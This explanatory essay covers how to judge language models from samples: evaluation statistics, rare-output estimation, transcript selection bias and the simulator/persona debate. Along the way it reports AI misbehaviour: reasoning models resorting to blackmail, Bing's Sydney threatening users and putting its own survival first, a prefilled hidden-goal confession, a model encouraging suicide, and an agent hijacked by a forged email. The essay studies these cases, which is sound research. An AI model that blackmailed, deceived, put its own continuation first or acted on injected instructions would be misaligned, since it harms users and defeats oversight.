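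A list also creates variety differently from repeated sampling, because all five jokes are in one text and the model writes the fifth after reading the other four. The list shows that the model can write five different jokes when it has to avoid repeating itself, but asking for a list doesn't change the distribution of answers to the original request.

Asking for the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all possible answers worked about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's lists covered 92.8 per cent of the valid answers after the plain request and 77.6 per cent after the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent.

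Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, asking for one answer at a time. For example, they told the 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. With the poet prompt, the effective number of directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from 17 to 29 within one model and from 44 to 120 across all 15. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but it could classify fewer of them.

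Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't undo the narrowing on their own. The only such change they tested was switching off Think's written reasoning, which lowered its accuracy without changing how varied its answers were. Prompting evidently recovers some variety, though it is unclear how much of that is new ideas. Two other methods change the training. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to sample more varied answers on demand, so that later reinforcement learning has more than one correct approach to work with, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens that each select a different kind of answer.

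### Other prompts, longer conversations and rare answers

If four in five answers to a prompt compare time to a river, one sample will probably show the usual answer. This is an advantage of a narrow distribution, but it applies only to the prompt that someone measured. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Even text-davinci-002 gave varied answers to some prompts, and when Janus had it imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly spread than the base model's.

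Small amounts of variety add up over a conversation. If a model gives its most common kind of reply 90 per cent of the time at each of 20 turns, only 12 per cent of conversations consist entirely of such replies. Different replies also lead the user to write different messages, so conversations that start the same way can end very differently.

Measures of variety also reveal little about rare answers. Suppose two models each give their usual answer 95 per cent of the time. The first model's other answers are all harmless variations, while one in a thousand of the second model's answers contains an insult. Their scores for variety would be almost identical.

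The context can change a post-trained model's behaviour considerably. In West and Potts's rock-paper-scissors games, every post-trained model became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues nearly tripled the spread of 15 models' answers with a single sentence that cast the models as poets. Both results come from narrow tasks, and neither measures a change in character as a whole. The shift was larger when Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models fictional office emails, and all four sometimes resorted to blackmail. Nobody could have predicted this from samples of the same models' jokes about coffee, however uniform the jokes were.

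## How many samples does it take to judge a model?

A hundred samples can show what a model usually does, but they will probably miss a problem that occurs once in 10,000 answers. How many samples a tester needs depends on how rare the behaviour is and whether the tester is asking about one prompt or all the prompts users might send.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester reads 100 transcripts and finds no sign of some behaviour. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the probability that n independent samples all lack it is (1 − p)^n. With 100 samples, that probability is 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent.

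(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 clean transcripts, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come out clean.

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations appears about ten times a day in a service with a million conversations a day. A test of 100 samples has a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and ruling out a rate that high takes about 300,000 samples in which the behaviour never appears.

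The rate is also uncertain when only a few samples show the behaviour. If 2 of 100 samples show it, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 0.2 to 7 per cent. With 20 of 1,000, it runs from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer claims to have cut a model's rate of harmful answers from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and a tester tries the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test. The chance that all 520 answers are harmless is 7.4 per cent at the lower rate and 0.5 per cent at the higher one, so this result multiplies the odds in favour of the developer's claim by about 14. Even a single harmful answer supports the claim, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

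If the claim is a reduction from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, a clean result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.3. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double those odds. Kaur concludes that such tests can support claims about common harms but not about very rare ones, unless the tester finds prompts that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

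These calculations assume that the tester knows which behaviour to look for. A standard estimate of the chance that the next sample shows a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.2 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if testers check it after every sample. Its experiments draw from 4,961 recorded sessions whose failures are labelled, so the true chance is known.

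### More samples or more prompts?

A hundred answers without misbehaviour to one prompt put an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves on that prompt, but not on others. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 1 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. If a tester picks one prompt at random and samples it 300 times, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 99 per cent. That chance falls to 5 per cent if the tester samples 300 random prompts once each.

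For a test with n questions and K sampled answers to each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question.

variance of the average score = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance between questions, which exists because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only W/K, while adding questions shrinks both terms.

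In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent across questions, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies the formula to different ways of dividing 1,000 answers.

| Questions | Answers per question | Typical error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |

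With 100 questions, going from one answer each to unlimited answers would reduce the error only from 5.0 to 2.9 points, while asking 400 questions once each would reduce it to 2.5. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which uses 64 trials per question, measures the share of the total variance that lies between questions, called the *intraclass correlation*. It is one third in Miller's example. At 1, every attempt at a question has the same result, so repeating the question adds no information. At 0, all the questions are equally hard, and another answer is as informative as another question.

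Repeated answers help more when a tester compares two models on the same questions, because some of the variation between questions cancels out. Miller finds that with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one to ten answers per question cuts the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions if sampling adds no noise. With one sampled answer per question, his formula gives about 3,900.

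Related questions give less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error on real results was three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. A hundred rewordings of one request are also much weaker evidence than a hundred different requests.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, the model's answers to each question would then be either always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and drawing more samples per question would no longer help.

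### How much do results change between runs?

Agents' scores vary noticeably even when the test stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models with two sets of tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They repeated each configuration ten times, for 60,000 runs. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 21.4 and 26.4 per cent of the issues with one set of tools.

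The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was often around 1.5 points. At that level, two runs differ by more than 3 points about 16 per cent of the time, so a new model's 3-point lead in a single run is weak evidence of progress. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. Temperature 0 also changed what the test measured, since the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the issues at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at 0.

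*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that about 54 per cent of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and that the average of five runs was still imprecise.

A model's average score can be steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the open model GLM-5.1, with an average score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed a formal check in all five runs and one failed in all five. The other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. One run would have been enough to estimate the overall score, but not to judge how the model does on a particular case.

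The variation can be extreme on long tasks, where an early difference affects everything that follows. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a task on which one run of a model scored zero and another completed the first stage. On another task, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model's other runs didn't reproduce it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studies a single coding task with 52 runs for each pairing it compares. This measures the spread on that task well but, by Miller's argument, gives little information about other tasks.

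Safety tests have the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers for each combination of prompt and temperature and found that a small Gemma model failed about 5.5 per cent of the time even at temperature 0. Estimates from only a few answers per prompt were close to zero.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for 92.5 per cent of prompts, and it recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt. The majority verdict is too lenient a standard for serious harms, because a model that complies with a dangerous request in 8 of 20 answers is still judged to refuse it.

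### Estimating outputs that nobody has seen

Testers can sometimes estimate how often a model shows a behaviour that is too rare to appear in their samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in a million even if every answer the tester sees is a refusal. In most of their experiments, they computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which they could do without the model ever writing it.

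The queries with the largest elicitation probabilities cause most of the risk, and a larger set of queries will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of these largest probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. They fit this law to the ten largest values in a small test and extrapolate to larger sets of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-largest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the largest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent for the worst query in 1,000 is then two thirds of the exponent for the worst in 100. If each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies the exponent by two thirds, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

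The method was tested on older Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all test sizes, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores was too low 72 per cent of the time.

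The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but if this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the rest were typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

Since the fit uses only ten values, it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to billions is untested.

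Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt makes a model choose one particular next token at temperature 0. They used very small models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

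Their best methods used *importance sampling*, which draws prompts from a distribution where the output is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces an output only when the prompt contains a word that appears in one prompt in a million. A tester puts the word in half of the test prompts, which makes it 500,000 times as common. If 15 per cent of all the test prompts produce the output, dividing by 500,000 gives a rate of 3 in 10 million.

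The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how likely a token is without finding a prompt that produces it. One version splits the network's final activations on each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. It did worse than importance sampling but better than guessing a constant.

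In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no prompt that triggers them. Activation extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu also criticise Wu and Hilton for using the true rates to adjust each method's estimates, since nobody would have those rates in practice.

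Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the previous one, and each step is easy to estimate. Their method was more accurate than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate.

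In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' answers. They estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer, with as few as 200 evaluations. A program builds the prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and the estimated rates depend on which model supplies the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues describe the rates as reference measurements, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

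*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. It samples from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers, then reweights those answers to correct for the steering. With 500 samples, this method can estimate harmful-output rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful output only 5 per cent of the time. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models.

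### Which transcripts get published

All these methods assume that the tester knows how the samples were drawn. People who share a transcript online usually choose it because it is striking. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one day and ten of them get a bizarre answer. If five of those ten post it, and only one of the other users posts an ordinary conversation, then five of the six posted transcripts show a behaviour that 1 in 100,000 users saw.

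Readers can't work out the rate from the number of posts either. A chatbot with 10,000 users and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would also give ten people a bizarre answer and lead to about five posts. To calculate the rate, readers would need to know how many conversations took place and what share of bizarre answers people post. Copies of the same transcript add no evidence about the rate.

Selection can also happen without intent to mislead. Suppose a user regenerates an answer until something odd appears, gets it on the seventh attempt and reports a rate of one in seven. If the true rate is 1 per cent, rates reported this way average 4.7 per cent, because an early success produces a very high figure. Choosing the number of attempts in advance and counting all the results avoids this bias.

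A developer who runs a benchmark ten times and publishes the highest score makes a similar error. If scores across runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten is typically about 2.3 points above the average.

Selected transcripts are still useful for some purposes. Macar and colleagues studied only chains of thought that had led to blackmail, which suited their question about what caused the blackmail. A reader who assumed those transcripts were typical would conclude that the models always choose blackmail.

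### What a useful report contains

A useful report gives the prompts and their source, the number of samples, the model version and settings, and the rule for choosing the examples it shows. Kaur also includes the scoring rule, because a stricter judge finds a higher rate in the same answers. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating before the test how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference.

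Suppose a tester picks 500 prompts at random from a described collection and draws 20 answers to each at the developer's default settings. A named program flags 14 of the 10,000 answers, and all 14 come from four of the prompts. The tester publishes two of the 14, chosen at random.

The overall rate is 0.14 per cent. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives a range of 0.08 to 0.23 per cent, which is too narrow because the answers come from only 500 prompts. The share of prompts that triggered the behaviour is 0.8 per cent, with a range of 0.2 to 2.0 per cent. Readers couldn't work out any of these figures from the two published transcripts alone, or learn from the overall rate alone that the behaviour was concentrated in four prompts.

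## What does one transcript show about a model?

Most readers judge a model from one conversation, often a screenshot, and conclude that "the model" can't do arithmetic or that it threatened somebody. Janus argued in the 2022 essay "Simulators" that this attributes the behaviour to the wrong thing.

### The exam and the laws of physics

Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student and not to those laws, under which another student can pass. Similarly, the model is the rule by which every text grows, while the characters, or simulacra, and their answers belong to one particular text. A wrong answer is therefore a simulacrum's answer, and the same model may give the right one in a text that starts from a different prompt.

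A base model learns to predict text whether or not it is true. If a prompt reads like a careless forum post, a careless answer is a good prediction, and a better model would predict it more reliably. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story from Janus's essay about a user who got a poor answer from GPT-3. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, which set up a text with a clever speaker, and GPT-3 gave a good answer.

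On this view, a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because it measures one way of asking.

Janus admits that the comparison is imperfect, since laws and students play different roles in the two cases. The laws of physics contain no knowledge of the course, which is in the student's head. A language model's knowledge is mostly in the network's parameters, which correspond to the laws. If nothing in training taught the network a fact, no prompt will bring it out, except by luck or by giving the answer away. Failures under many different prompts are therefore evidence about the model, even though students' failures, however many, are not evidence against physics.

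### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how the chatbot took on an alter ego called "Sydney", declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. One user reported that the chatbot told him it would probably choose its own survival over his if it had to choose.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that such conversations don't reveal a real model behind the polite one, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". The training text includes many stories about rejected lovers and machines that turn on their makers. Each message in a conversation adds to the prompt, so a user can steer the chatbot into one of these stories without meaning to. Similarly, a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions, shows that the model can generate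 unpleasant characters, but it doesn't uncover a hidden one with plans of its own.

By the same reasoning, the polite character isn't the authentic voice either.

Bing is an awkward example for a claim about base models because it was a commercial product, and companies shape those with instructions and fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues say they don't know how far fine-tuning changes their account. We can't tell from the published conversations how much of the behaviour came from the users' messages, Microsoft's instructions or the training.

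In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, what made it different from other assistants. They wrote the first words of its reasoning themselves: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep the goal hidden. An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The Anthropic researchers find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. The inserted words already implied a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a plausible one. A reader who saw the continuation without the inserted words would take it for a confession.

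### Possible, frequent or absent

A transcript shows that an output is possible in its context, which includes any hidden instructions and any earlier messages that a screenshot leaves out. It gives little evidence of how often the output occurs unless the number of attempts is known. If someone got a threat on the first attempt, the rate of threats for that prompt is probably above 5 per cent, since a lower rate would produce one on the first attempt less than one time in 20. If it was the only threat found in a million conversations, the same reasoning shows only that the rate is probably above about 1 in 20 million. People who share transcripts rarely mention the number of attempts.

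Even a first attempt, honestly reported, is weak evidence of how often a model does something, because it is consistent with any rate from 5 to 100 per cent. One transcript is even weaker evidence that a model never does something, since a single polite reply rules out only that the model is rude more than 95 per cent of the time.

One transcript also can't show why a chatbot said something false. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three cases and tell them apart by comparing replies. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers when the user regenerates the reply. A chatbot whose training text ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may consistently name France, the 2018 winner, as the champion because its information is out of date. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also repeat itself, but its story has to change depending on what the listener knows.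 In their example, it plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows the car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to each about a different thing, so an investigator can expose the deception by playing both customers and comparing the conversations.

A single transcript is more informative when token probabilities are available. A program can run the finished text through the network once and add up the surprisals of its tokens, and the totals can be used to compare prompts. If a strange reply has a surprisal of 400 bits under one prompt and 390 bits under another, it is about 1,000 times as probable under the second. The surprisals of individual tokens can also show where the reply went wrong. If one token had a surprisal of 12 bits and the tokens after it had ordinary surprisals, the strangeness came from a single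 unlucky draw. These calculations require the complete prompt, and some companies no longer provide the probabilities.

### How well one reply separates two hypotheses

A reply's value as evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the reply is under one hypothesis than under another. Another experiment by Marks and colleagues gives realistic numbers.

In one experiment, a user's message sets two tasks, and a coin flip chooses between them. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message ends just before the result of the flip, and the model continues the user's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 versions of the message, its base model typically gave each result about 50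 per cent.

Suppose someone tests an unknown model with this message to find out whether it leans towards the harmless task, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, or produces heads and tails about equally often, as the base model does. Among responses that give either result, the leaning model produces "heads" 98.9 per cent of the time and "tails" 1.1 per cent of the time.

- If the reply is "tails", it is about 44 times as probable under the fair hypothesis (50 / 1.1). A tester who thought the hypotheses equally likely should now be 98 per cent sure that the model treats the coin as fair.
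- If the reply is "heads", it is twice as probable under the leaning hypothesis (98.9 / 50). The tester should be only 66 per cent sure that the model leans.

Now suppose the model replies that the coin landed on its edge. This reply is much stranger, and a user would be much more likely to share it. But if each kind of model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even this reply gives the tester no evidence about which kind of model wrote it.

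The tester's earlier evidence also counts. If previous tests had made leaning 100 times as likely as fairness, one "tails" would reduce those odds to a little over 2 to 1, so leaning would still be more likely.

The average log-likelihood ratio per reply is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the model is fair, this is 1.56 nats, so about three replies are typically enough for odds of 100 to 1. If the model leans, it is 0.63 nats, and the tester needs about seven replies. A tester with access to the token probabilities doesn't need to sample, because a single next-token distribution contains both percentages.

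### Is "simulator" just another word for "predictor"?

The vocabulary of simulators has had critics from the start. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes doubts that it adds much to saying that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. Barnes gives an example in which a prompt promises a blog post but contains only the title, then asks what the post says about the history of its field. The model describes a post that isn't there, probably because its training data contains many documents with missing text. A proponent of the simulator view told Barnes that no training could teach a model to tell this case from one where the prompt includes the text, because the model simulates somebody browsing either way. Barnes replies that copying a quotation and inventing one are different operations inside the network, so training could probably teach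 the model to tell the two cases apart.

*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* (2023) makes a similar point with film reviews. Its prompts ask for reviews of nonexistent films by characters known for their honesty. An accurate simulation of an honest person would admit to never having heard of the film, but the model writes the review because a review usually follows such an introduction. The review therefore isn't evidence that the character lies.

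One commenter on Barnes's post defends the "simulator" vocabulary as a reminder that the training text came from many different writers, so different contexts make different characters likely. In this view, thinking of a model as a single agent, or as a parrot that understands nothing, hides this. The defence is reasonable, but the exam argument works without the word, because it depends only on a model's probabilities being conditional on the prompt, which Barnes accepts.

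In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt objects that the word "simulation" suggests the network runs one imagined scene with a definite author. His example is a prompt in the style of a news report, in which the politician John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few samples, he judged that an OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even then, the model would have been predicting the next token from a whole range of possible sources, not from one particular writer and date.

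Greenblatt also shows that a model can predict human writing well but generate text that doesn't resemble it. Suppose a developer adds a new token that never occurs in the training text and gives it a probability of 1 per cent at every step. The model's average penalty when predicting existing text rises by only 0.01 nats per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the chance that the new token appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 per cent. Training doesn't constrain what the model does after that token, because no training text contains it. A long transcript can therefore reveal a fault that a prediction test would miss.

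Several commenters answered that "Simulators" never claimed to describe the inside of the network. In their reading, the text evolves, and the model is the rule for extending it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the word "predictor" for much the same reasons as Greenblatt, according to a comment by one of its authors, who called the disagreement terminological. That seems right for transcripts, since both sides agree that one text is one draw from a conditional distribution. "Predictor" is still less likely to make readers imagine a small world inside the network.

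### Models with a default character

"Simulators" appeared shortly before ChatGPT, and most people now talk to models that have had post-training. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this training leaves a model that "only ever simulates one character", the helpful assistant. If so, the exam comparison is much weaker, because the same character produces every transcript.

Marks and colleagues develop a more careful version, which they call the persona selection model. In this account, a base model learns to write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits predict much of what the model does. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it produce text expressing a wish to harm people, which is hard to explain unless the training changed the character the model portrays. The effect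 disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, since inserting it unasked suggests a malicious character and writing it on request only suggests an obliging one.

A threat in reply to a question about the weather is much stronger evidence about a chatbot's default character than a threat in a thriller that the user requested.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that post-training ties models only loosely to their default character, the Assistant. According to *assistant axis*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the study mapped 275 characters in the activations of three open models. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the Assistant and ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide. Keeping its activations within a normal range reduced the problem. The first few replies in that conversation would have been poor evidence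 about the last ones.

The default character can also disappear when the format changes. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued with the technical contents of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. But the Assistant's traits sometimes appear in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This happened in the coin experiment, where the model was continuing the user's message. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given the beginning of a document on making anthrax.

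Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything such a model does, and they describe a possible failure that no single transcript could reveal. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies. Or it might switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is honest about not knowing. In the second case each conversation would look truthful, and a reader would have to compare several to detect the deception.

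Critics doubt the theory for other reasons. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) calls it an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested one version of it by training the model on invented documents saying that Qwen3 falsely believes some claim. A model that only predicts its own character should then act as if the claim were true. Qwen3 did so to a moderate degree when the false belief was harmless, and much less when acting on it would hurt the user. When the same information was in the prompt instead, the model didn't adopt the belief at all. In this one model, the character explains at most part of the behaviour.

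These findings affect how much a single failure shows about a model. Suppose a base model that knows the answer to an exam question gives it in only 20 per cent of continuations, because the others add more questions or imitate a struggling student. One continuation without the answer is then very weak evidence of ignorance, since it is only 1.25 times as probable from a model that doesn't know the answer as from one that does (1 / 0.8). After post-training, a model that knows the answer might give it 90 per cent of the time, which makes a wrong reply 10 times as probable from a model that doesn't know it (1 / 0.1). One mistake is therefore much stronger evidence of ignorance in a chat model than in a base model. A correct answer that is hard to guess shows knowledge in either kind of model, provided that the prompt didn't contain it.

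### When the text has consequences

The distinction between a model and its characters matters less when the model's text can cause real actions. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot may be able to send email, post on social media or use a bank account. Someone tricked into sending it real money would take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a role. They conclude that the difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that plays such an agent starts to look moot.

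For harm of this kind, the important question is often whether it can happen at all. One run in which an agent empties a customer's account shows that the model, instructions and tools together can do it, whichever character the model was playing. A bank that learns of such a run has good reason to restrict the agent's access before anyone has measured how often this happens.

The exam comparison also fails on responsibility. Nobody made the laws of physics or can revise them after an accident, but a developer chose the model's training and the bank chose its instructions and tools, so both can change what they chose. Finding out which character was speaking still helps them decide what to change. If the harmful run began with a forged email that cast the agent as an accomplice, the bank can stop the agent from acting on instructions in emails. If it began with an ordinary request, the default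 character is at fault, and that character also handles every other customer's requests.
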